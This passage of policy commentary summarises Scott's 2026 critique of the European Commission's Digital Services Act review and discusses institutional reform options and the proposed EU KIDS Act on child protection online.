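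Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, doubts that the Commission wants much criticism, since much of the consultation falls over the Christmas holidays and a review of the EU's competition rules for large platforms concluded that those rules were working well. He reports that senior officials have told civil-society groups to expect a smaller role in individual cases, partly because the Commission is preparing to defend its decisions in court. Giving these groups a smaller role may produce stronger cases, but it would reduce participation just as the Commission is making more consequential judgements.

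Scott would rather the Commission use the review to examine whether the DSA keeps people safer and whether Europe has the right institutions to enforce it. The second question could cover proposals for a vote on guidelines, a separate agency for risk assessment, or a citizens' assembly on lawful speech. The Commission has to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. Parliament can ask for an amendment, but only the Commission can formally propose one, so any reform that reduces the Commission's discretion will probably need sustained pressure from members of Parliament.

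The proposed EU KIDS Act may give the legislature an earlier opportunity. The Commission's consultation on it closed on 3 December 2026. If the proposal reaches Parliament and the Council, they could decide how far platforms must go to protect children. For example, they could decide whether infinite scroll is acceptable for minors, instead of leaving the Commission to settle that question in its case against TikTok.
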